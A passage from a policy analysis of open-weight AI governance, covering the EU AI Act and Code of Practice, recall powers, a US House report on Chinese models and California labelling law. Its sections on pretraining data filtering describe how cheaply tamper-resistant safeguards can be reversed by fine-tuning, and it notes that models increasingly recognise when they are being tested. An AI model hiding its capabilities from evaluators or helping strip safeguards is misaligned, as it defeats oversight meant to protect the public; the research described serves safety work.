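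Even if California won in court, it could collect its $1 million penalty only from property the developer holds in the United States, because courts generally refuse to enforce penalties another country's government imposes.

### The House report on Chinese models

Two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee, asked American companies which AI models they use. The Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the results on 20 November. The joint investigation took seven months and used three companies as case studies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

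The committees found that companies throughout the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. They attributed the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative. They also argued that much of China's progress comes from extracting the abilities of American models, and that open release is a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Finally, they found that the risks are growing and that ordinary tests may miss some of them.

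Airbnb shows how little contact there can be between a model's developer and its user. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, where one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A regulator would therefore have found no payments to Chinese developers, no contracts with them and no data sent to China.

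The committee chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Inspectors can find a radio on a tower, but a model is harder to trace because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The chairmen expect that replacing such models could take months. Experts can sometimes establish a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of known models, but a company that sells only a hosted product keeps its weights private.

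The finding that use is widespread fits the figures from OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks. The case studies are weaker evidence of scale, because the committees chose only three companies and described them as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The claim about strategy is more open to dispute than the one about use. The Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Chinese Communist Party owns the newspaper, but the point about costs is reasonable, since the committees themselves cite low prices as one reason for the models' success.

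### What governments can still do

Fines are hard to collect from a company with no assets that the regulator can seize. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, more than €90 million in total. They have struggled to collect the money. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but such an order is also hard to enforce abroad.

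Governments have more power over hosted services than over released weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data-protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 model stayed on Hugging Face, where Italians could still download them.

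Some Chinese developers have business in Europe to protect. Alibaba sells cloud services there, and Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software through an expanded partnership with Alibaba's cloud division. Siemens can demand documents by contract, and Alibaba could lose revenue if it defied the Commission. A laboratory that only uploads weights doesn't have these reasons to cooperate.

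The most dependable method is to regulate the local companies that use or host a foreign model. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees made 12 recommendations. These include an AI "bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The bill of materials would address the tracking problem, provided suppliers know where their models came from. A ban would work best where the government is the customer. Neither would affect a criminal who runs the weights privately. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

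Export restrictions control what leaves a country, so they do not keep out weights released abroad. The US Commerce Department has put Zhipu, the developer of GLM 5.3, on its Entity List, which limits what Americans may send to the company but does not stop them from downloading what it publishes.

Governments can also test open weights without the developer's help. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) describes the aim as learning what different technologies can and can't do, so the tests don't enforce the Act. But the same access would help the AI Office. Since 10 August, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* has set out how providers must give the Commission access to their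 models and how it can appoint independent experts. These experts can download an open-weight model themselves, but they would still need the developer to explain its training data, which an uncooperative developer abroad can keep secret.

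## Which developer duties still work after weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still show an authority how it tested the model, but it can't see what other people do with their copies. Developers' legal duties fall into three groups: work they finish before release, records of their own conduct, and tasks that require them to keep monitoring or controlling the model. The table lists the main duties in that order.

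| Duty | What an open-weight developer can do | What an authority can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and assess its risks | As much as a closed developer, before release | Repeat the tests on the published weights |
| Choose and filter training data | As much as a closed developer, before training | The developer's records, and whether the model lacks the removed knowledge |
| Document the model | As much as a closed developer | Whether the documents match the published files |
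| Keep records of decisions and safeguards | As much as a closed developer | The records themselves, on request |
| Protect weights from theft | Only until release | Security records from before release |
| Monitor use | Watch its own services and public sources | Whether it runs reporting channels and follows up reports |
| Report serious incidents | Report those it learns of | Whether it missed incidents that the press or police reported |
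| Fix flaws | Publish a new version and a warning | Whether it published them, but not who installed them |

### Testing and documentation

Open release makes a developer's tests easier to check. A company can change a hosted model at any time, but published weights stay the same, so an authority can examine the same version that the developer tested. The authority can also test whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge, but only the developer's records show which training data it removed and why.

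Developers can also write good safety documentation before release, though many don't when it is voluntary. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 75% of them included safety information, but only 21% referred to an acceptable-use policy. Popular models did not have fuller safety documentation than less popular ones. The 75% figure probably overstates how well developers document safety, because many cards warned only that a model might produce harmful content and didn't explain how anyone had tested it.

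### How the Code of Practice treats open release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats open release as one factor in a model's risk, not as a reason for exemption. Its safety and security chapter is for companies that sign the Code and have models with systemic risk.

The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer makes them available for public download or securely deletes them. Until then, the developer must secure them against outsiders and its own staff, for example by keeping a register of every device that stores them. This matters even to a company that plans to publish, because it may decide against publishing after testing the model, and a theft could prevent it from keeping the weights private.

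A model is also exempt from the security duty if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. When a company publishes a model's weights, the duty therefore ends for every less capable closed model. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so many closed models may become exempt soon after release.

Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin in case someone bypasses or disables the safeguards. The safeguards must be robust enough for the way the developer plans to distribute the model, including against fine-tuning. Testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and the assessment must cover versions with few or no safeguards.

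Together, these provisions set a demanding standard for open-weight models. A developer should have to show that the model's risks are acceptable without its safeguards, unless it can show that the safeguards survive determined tampering. The Code doesn't state this so directly, and each signatory defines its own levels of acceptable risk, so a lenient company still has considerable freedom.

The notice rules are less suited to open release. A signatory must complete its general safety framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and send it to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. By the release date, it must also provide a report on the model that includes test results and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

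If the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The company must first send an interim report, but this needs to contain only its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risks, not the detailed test results. If those results later worried the AI Office, the company could still restrict access to a hosted model, but the public could have downloaded an open-weight model three weeks earlier.

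Record-keeping duties work equally well for open and closed models. A signatory must keep its descriptions of the model, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. If something goes wrong, the AI Office can use these records to reconstruct what the company knew when it decided to publish the model.

### Monitoring and incident reports

The Code requires signatories to monitor a model until they retire it from the market, but most of the methods it suggests work without access to private copies. A developer can collect feedback, pay people who find flaws, and look for signs of the model in malware, software repositories and public forums. If the developer runs its own service on the model, it must monitor that service too.

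Signatories must normally also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights gives evaluators the released version, but the developer may still have to share a less restricted version that it kept private.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest further indirect methods, such as studying how people abuse comparable hosted models and examining modified versions that others have published. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They acknowledge that developers using these methods still cannot see most use. Data from hosted services is also likely to be misleading, because criminals who want to avoid detection have good reason to run the weights themselves.

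Under the Code, a company's deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from when it learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and report what it knows.

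An open-weight developer can meet this duty and still report very little. If the people who attacked South Korea's banks ran DeepSeek's weights on their own computers, DeepSeek could have learned of the attack only from others. An authority can fault a developer for ignoring public evidence, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that a model is safe.

A developer can publish a fixed version of a model, but existing copies don't change until users replace them. This also limits what an order made after release can achieve.

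### Who has signed, and Z.ai's alternative

By September 2026, several companies that publish open-weight models had signed the full Code, including Mistral AI, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and Amazon, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025).

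Most of the signatories' open models are probably too small for the safety chapter to apply. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 probably has systemic risk, has not signed. The provisions on open release have therefore had few practical tests.

Z.ai hasn't signed either, but its framework with Concordia AI covers many of the same topics. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, based on what a well-resourced person could get the model to do after modifying its weights. If a model is too risky to publish immediately but not too risky to use at all, they recommend releasing it in stages.

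A staged release delays public access to a dangerous ability but doesn't remove it. GLM-5.3 is an example. Z.ai first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners some time to prepare, but the published model could still produce the attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI reported.

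### Safeguards meant to last after release

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining, the long first stage of training, have generally been easy to remove. Researchers have therefore tried to stop models from learning dangerous material in the first place.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the full data, and the others learned from data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A search for suspicious keywords first flagged 8–9% of documents. The strictest filter removed all of these, while a milder one used a small AI classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

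The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, excluding those a model could answer from the wording of the options alone. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, scoring no better than chance in one format, but showed no overall loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

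However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also seems to do little about general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, that don't depend on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training data, since the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

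A later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that someone with suitable data and skills could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard with less than $100 of computing. Its own experiment used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models. But further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, and even the largest model needed about $80 of computing. These specialised models are smaller than frontier language models, and their developers usually publish the weights.

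Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got better results by combining filtering with active suppression. They trained models of up to about one billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At the largest size, reversing this took 20 times as much further training as reversing filtering alone, but that was still only about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the original training. At the smallest size, it took only three times as much as reversing filtering alone, so the method may become more useful as models grow. The models also became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

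A more precise filter also helped, but less. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens, because removing whole documents can discard a lot of useful text. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, token-level filtering was about twice as hard to reverse as ordinary filtering.

None of these experiments tested cyberattack ability. Filtering may work poorly there, because attacking software draws on the same programming knowledge that developers want their models to have. It is also uncertain whether the results hold for much larger models such as Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in these studies.

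### The AI Security Institute's recommendations

AISI researchers worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards and with better ways to monitor and reduce risks after release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites AISI's 2025 work in support of evaluating a model's safety before release and testing it again after modification to see whether it still behaves as intended.

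The original developer can evaluate the model before release, but only the person who modifies it can be sure of testing the modified version. The law gives that person little reason to do so. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to make someone a provider under the Commission's guidelines. The original developer should therefore try removing the safeguards itself and test the result before publishing the weights.

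### How far to move legal duties before release

The evidence supports concentrating legal duties on the period before release, when a developer can still change the model or decide not to publish it. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, so companies' own policies are not enough. A law could require every developer of a very capable open-weight model to assess it as if its safeguards were gone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning.

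The case for requiring a particular safeguard is much weaker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists training data curation and realistic tampering tests among the field's unsolved problems. A legal duty to filter data could impose costs on every developer without providing lasting protection. But developers choose their data before training, so a review just before release comes too late to influence that choice. The law could reasonably require them to decide before a large training run how they will handle dangerous material, and to record their reasons.

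Tests before release will also miss some risks. People may later give a model better tools or find better ways to train it, and Tse and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. They also point out that risk can add up over many releases, even if each model seems only slightly more dangerous than those already available. Developers should therefore keep some duties after release, but only ones they can still perform, such as watching public sources, reporting incidents they learn of and warning users about serious flaws.

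For open-weight models with systemic risk, the Code should require signatories to submit the full model report at least 15 business days before they publish the weights, with no option to send it afterwards. The AI Office could then raise objections while signatories could still act on them. The extra wait would be modest compared with the time already needed for testing, since the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

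## Recalling or correcting a model that has already been downloaded

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to withdraw or recall it. The provider of an open-weight model can take down its own files, but Article 93 gives the Commission no power over people who have already downloaded copies.

### What the Commission can require

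According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 93*, the Commission can request these measures where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, training summaries and EU representatives;
- measures to reduce risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU;
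- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first power works well for open models when the fault is in the documentation, because a provider can publish a missing training summary at any time. But it works badly when the fault is in the weights, such as when the provider ignored copyright opt-outs during training.

Article 93 sets no separate condition for a recall, so the Commission doesn't have to evaluate the model first. A court would still expect good evidence, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

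Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure risks the same fine as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models, even though the measure is called a "request". The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. An open-weight developer can't promise much about copies it has already released, so its most useful commitments would concern the next version, such as a commitment to test it for longer before publication.

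Providers also have a right to be heard. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. During that time, anyone who heard that a popular model might be withdrawn could download it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, so this is the most useful power for open models if the Commission uses it before the weights are public. But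 the Commission created the power in a regulation about procedure, and Article 93 of the Act doesn't mention interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the Act doesn't support it.

### What "recall" can mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure aiming to have a system returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled after deployers have received it. The 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 3* shows.

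The natural solution is to apply the same meanings to models. To withdraw a model, the provider would delete its download pages and stop selling access to it. To recall one, the provider would also ask people who have copies to stop using them and delete them. Returning a file isn't useful, because the sender may keep a copy.

Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds, and the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent failures. A provider that deleted its files, warned users and asked the main hosts to stop hosting the model would therefore probably have complied, even if most copies survived. This is fair to the provider, but full compliance with a recall may leave the danger almost unchanged.

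The definition of recall also refers only to systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If the same limit applies to models, a recall wouldn't cover a hobbyist's copy.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has new enforcement powers but prefers to start with informal technical talks, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. According to Mätzler, more than 30 providers received the AI Office's first formal requests in August, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. These could help it learn about problems with downloaded copies that the original developer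 never sees.

On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Those incidents involved hosted models, which OpenAI could switch off. The Commission does not appear to have asked for any model to be withdrawn or recalled so far.

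Until August 2027, the Commission cannot ask providers to recall or correct models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For newer models, staffing will limit what the Commission can do. The AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit could assess a dangerous release, but it is probably too small to also search the internet for copies.

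### An imagined recall

Suppose a company in Paris publishes a systemic-risk model under the Apache 2.0 licence. Six weeks later, the AI Office finds that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and the Commission requests a recall. The table shows what happens to the copies that have already been downloaded.

| Where the copies are | Whom an authority could order to act | Legal basis | Likely result |
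|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own pages and services | The developer | Article 93 of the AI Act | Official downloads and hosted access stop quickly |
| Copies that others uploaded to repositories such as Hugging Face | The repository | The Digital Services Act, if the files count as illegal content | Known copies probably disappear, but new ones appear |
| Cloud companies that offer the model to customers | The host, if it supplies an AI system | National authorities' powers over AI systems under the AI Act | Large hosts in the EU stop, while some abroad continue |
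| Companies' own servers | The company | The same powers, or data-protection law | Products change, but internal use is hard to find |
| Private computers | Usually nobody | Criminal law, if possession is an offence | Copies remain |
| Peer-to-peer networks | Websites that list the files, and internet providers | Court orders under national law | The files are harder to find but still available |
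| Fine-tuned versions | Whoever published or uses each one | The law that applies to that copy | Many remain under other names |

The developer can delete its own page on Hugging Face, but not copies that other people have uploaded. The AI Act gives the Commission no direct way to order Hugging Face to delete those copies, because Article 93 covers only providers, and the Act's definitions of importers and distributors cover only AI systems, not models.

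The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers another way to get copies removed if they are illegal. It requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a service that knows about such content can become liable if it doesn't remove it promptly. Illegal content includes files that break any EU rule, but it isn't clear that these copies do. The Commission's request binds only the developer, and Apache 2.0 still allows everyone else to share the model, so a volunteer who re-uploads it free of charge has probably done nothing unlawful. Hugging Face would probably remove the copies anyway if the Commission explained the danger, since its own terms allow it.

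Cloud companies are easier to find than volunteers, but how the law applies to them again depends on what they supply. A company that offers a chatbot or an agent that runs on the model supplies an AI system. If an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, national authorities can order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. Their power to act against a company that sells only raw access to the model is less certain. A cloud company that only rents out servers may not know which models its customers run.

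The same powers over AI systems apply to a manufacturer that has built the model into its products. Data-protection authorities can sometimes go further. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said they may order a model deleted if its developer processed personal data unlawfully. That power would not help here, because this model's fault is its hacking ability. Most businesses would stop using a recalled model even without an order, because they could face lawsuits if it caused harm. But they would first have to hear about the recall, and the developer has no list of the businesses using its model.

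A law against copies on private computers would have to make possession an offence, as the British bill on child sexual abuse image generators does. A similar ban on a general-purpose model would make many ordinary users criminals as soon as it took effect.

Peer-to-peer networks have no central server to shut down, because users send parts of a file to one another. Courts in several EU countries have ordered internet providers to block websites that list pirated films on such networks. Those cases relied on copyright, but the developer of an Apache-licensed model has already given everyone permission to copy it.

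Fine-tuned versions are the hardest to trace. A repository can find exact copies of a model by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, and so does compressing the weights to run on a smaller computer. The people responsible for the model can also change. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. A request to DeepSeek to recall R1 would place no duty on Perplexity. DeepSeek had also published six smaller models made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. They contain none of R1's weights, so a recall of R1 might not cover them, even if they had learned the dangerous ability that prompted it.

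### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and DeepSeek

Companies have tried to limit the spread of weights, with little success. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a peer-to-peer download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent copyright takedown notices, and GitHub removed a popular download tool, but the files kept circulating. Within days, programmers were running the smallest model on a laptop.

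Meta had a better legal position than most open developers would have, because its licence forbade people to pass the weights on. But it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, since a computer produces them through training. Four months after the leak, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which left little reason to pursue copies of the old one.

Microsoft's experience with WizardLM-2 is closer to a recall. In April 2024, a team of its researchers published the models under Apache 2.0. The team took them down about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to run a test for toxic output that the company required before release. By then people had copied the models, and they uploaded the copies to Hugging Face. Hosting companies went on to sell access to the largest published version. The models stayed available even though Microsoft withdrew them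 voluntarily and much faster than the Commission could have acted. However, Microsoft doesn't seem to have pressed repositories to remove the copies, and the missing test was not evidence of serious danger. Repositories and hosts would probably cooperate more if a model could help people attack hospitals.

Italy's order against DeepSeek in January 2025 affected its app but not the weights of its R1 model. The app collected Italians' data, but people who run R1 on their own computers send DeepSeek nothing. In the same week, Microsoft and Amazon made R1 available through their own cloud services. This was a reasonable result for privacy, since Italians could still use the model without sending data to China, but it would have been a poor one if the model itself had been dangerous.

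### The shutdown of two hosted models in June 2026

In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic temporarily disabled Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers worldwide. Khawam recounts that the US Commerce Department had required a licence for any foreign person to access them, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

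One letter to one company therefore stopped all authorised use of two of the world's most capable models. No government could have done this to Kimi K3 after its release. Because the company controlled all authorised access, the measure also went far beyond its legal purpose, and American customers lost access under a rule about exports. Businesses that rely on open weights avoid this risk, but they would lose that protection if a recall power could reach every copy.

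### Revoking a licence in California

California has tried to control modified models through their licences. The *California AI Transparency Act* (California Legislature, 2024) requires developers of generative AI to put hidden, machine-readable labels in the images, video and audio their systems produce. As first passed, it covered systems with more than a million monthly users. If a developer licensed its system, the contract had to require the licensee to keep the labelling function. A developer that learned a licensee had disabled this function had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

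This rule conflicted with open licences. Apache 2.0 grants "irrevocable" permission and sets no condition about labels. Companies build on open software because, as Slater explains, the original developer generally can't withdraw permission from people who have already downloaded it. To comply with the Californian rule, a developer would have had to use a custom licence that it could cancel. Every business that built on the model would then have depended on that developer's decisions.

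The revocation rule took effect on 2 August 2026 and lasted about two months. An amending bill, SB 1000, at first kept compulsory termination, and a coalition that included GitHub objected. The final version became law on 30 September and took effect immediately, according to CalMatters (2026). If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, the developer now has 72 hours to either end the licensee's permission or notify the licensee of the violation. After receiving a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and distributing it, and must report back. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't reply, the developer must tell the state's attorney general.

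A developer that uses Apache 2.0 can send a notice and leave its licence unchanged. The statute itself requires the licensee to stop, even though the licence is permanent. This is a much better way to regulate an open model than revocation, because the state can enforce the duty against the person who removed the label.

SB 1000 also says that developers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees. That makes the duty manageable, but anonymous users will rarely receive a notice. The change matters because SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026), so someone who publishes a small image generator from home may now have to add labels. The labeling duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, and the label must be extremely difficult to remove. The law doesn't make clear how much a developer must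 do when users can rewrite the software that adds the label.

A 2025 California amendment also regulates repositories directly. It bars websites that offer source code or weights for download from knowingly providing a generative AI system that does not add the required labels. The rule is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and SB 1000 kept the definition of hosting platform that the rule depends on. Because the user threshold is gone, the rule could apply to thousands of small models. A repository that received a complaint about one of them might delete the model without checking, because it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

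### What an order can achieve

An order works best before publication. For a systemic-risk model, the AI Office should learn from the provider's notification that a release may be coming, and an interim measure could then stop it. The Commission would still need initial evidence that the provider had broken the Act. Evidence that the model is dangerous might not be enough if the provider had done all the required testing.

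The effect of a recall order after publication depends largely on the model's size. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 would lose access if the main hosting companies stopped offering it. Criminals with enough money could rent servers and load the weights themselves, but they would need more skill and might leave payment records. A 7-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary laptop, so an order would hardly affect anyone who had already downloaded it.

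Correcting a model can sometimes be more effective than recalling it. Programs that load a model by name from Hugging Face usually check for a newer version each time. If the developer replaces the faulty files under the same name, many of these programs will switch to the new ones automatically, whereas deleting the page could lead users to look for an old copy elsewhere. Replacing the files doesn't reach companies that have saved their own copy or set their programs to use a specific version, and a criminal can refuse the update. The method therefore suits accidental faults, such as a tendency to write insecure code, better than abilities that people want to misuse.

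The EU could make recalls more effective by letting the Commission send notices directly to repositories and commercial hosts. A notice would identify the model and its known copies, give the recipient a few days to stop offering them or object, and allow a quick appeal. Security researchers should keep controlled access to the weights so they can study the danger and build defences. Hosts outside the EU might ignore such notices, as foreign developers can. The Commission should reserve notices for grave dangers, because each mistaken one would interrupt businesses that chose an open model partly so that nobody could switch it off.

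## Whether exemptions move duties and risk to downstream users

The EU's open-source exemption frees a model's developer from writing documentation for integrators, the companies that build the model into products, but integrators keep all their own duties. A company that builds a high-risk product on an exempt model must meet the same requirements as one that builds on a closed model, but Article 53 gives it no right to the information that the provider of a closed model must supply. The integrator mainly loses a description of the training data and how the developer curated it.

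### A hiring tool built on an exempt model

Suppose a 40-person firm in Lyon downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on old job applications and sells employers a tool that ranks applicants. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk fields, so the firm's duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The firm must document the tool and assess for itself whether the tool complies. Under the July 2026 amendments (text on EUR-Lex), a small firm may use a simplified form for the documentation, but the tool has to meet the same standards.

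*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes what suppliers could share to help with each of these duties. The table applies this analysis to the hiring tool.

| What the firm must show | What it can learn by itself | What only the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| It has found and reduced the tool's risks (Article 9) | How the tool ranks applicants, including when employers misuse it | Which risks the developer found, and what it did about them |
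| Its data are relevant and representative, and it has checked them for bias (Article 10) | The quality of its own fine-tuning and test data | The sources, filtering and bias checks of the original training data |
| The tool is accurate, robust and secure (Article 15) | Error rates for different groups, and resistance to manipulated CVs | Known triggers of failure, and flaws it hasn't published |
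| The tool keeps records of its operation (Article 12) | Everything, if it runs the model itself | Very little that matters here |
| It monitors the tool after sale and reports serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Problems that its own customers report | Problems that other companies using the model have reported |

The firm can learn a lot by testing the model on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age, then comparing the rankings. The amendments let it use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if it strictly needs the data to find and correct bias and protects them properly. An open model makes some of this work easier because the firm can keep the same version of the weights for years and log everything the model does. Schnurr points out that a company using a model through a programming interface typically can't see the supplier's logs.

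But tests find only what the firm thinks to look for. The tool might mark down people who mention a long illness, and the firm could easily miss this if it tested only for bias by sex and ethnic origin. A developer that had noticed a similar pattern could tell the firm where to look.

Training data pose a harder legal problem. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems that involve model training to use data sets of adequate quality. This clearly covers the job applications the firm used for fine-tuning, but it is less clear whether it covers the trillions of tokens the original developer used. Schnurr suggests suppliers should share information about those data where relevant. If Article 10 does cover them, the firm can't fully comply unless the developer has volunteered that information. The more workable reading is that the firm is responsible for its own data and for how the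 finished tool behaves.

The information gap also affects employers and applicants. The firm has to give employers instructions that explain the tool's limits, but it can pass on only what it knows. Applicants usually don't know which model ranked them.

### What developers publish voluntarily

A hiring firm probably won't get much voluntary help with bias from model developers. Chae and colleagues surveyed the cards of 500 popular models. Only 183 models had a card with any term about harmful bias or homogenisation, while 288 had one with a term about information security. Even fewer cards probably include test results that the firm could use.

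Chae and colleagues also describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers often train a model on text or ratings that another model produced, but they rarely disclose this in a standard way. An integrator then can't tell whether a model's behaviour comes from its developer's choices or from an earlier model. They propose a standard "safety card" that would list these influences and report how the model behaved in realistic tests. They also want licences to include an acceptable-use policy. The card would help integrators, but a developer whose licence forbids a long list of uses could lose its EU exemption.

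Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs that developers on Hugging Face were responding to the AI Act. They collected about 4.2 million cards for public models, datasets and applications created by 2 September 2026, along with user discussions and records of changes, and searched them for the Act's name and number. Two people separately classified every match, then resolved their disagreements. After they removed false matches and text in other languages, 1,394 cards remained, or 0.033% of the total.

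Of these, 1,012 belonged to models, and 955 of those included a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners said that their model complied, while others made users responsible for following the Act. The study doesn't count how many did each, so it doesn't show how often developers try to pass on their duties. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements focus on who is responsible and seldom explain how anyone complies. In nine model or dataset cards, the owners claimed that all or part of the Act did not apply. One of them treated the Commission's non-binding figure of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a threshold in the Act.

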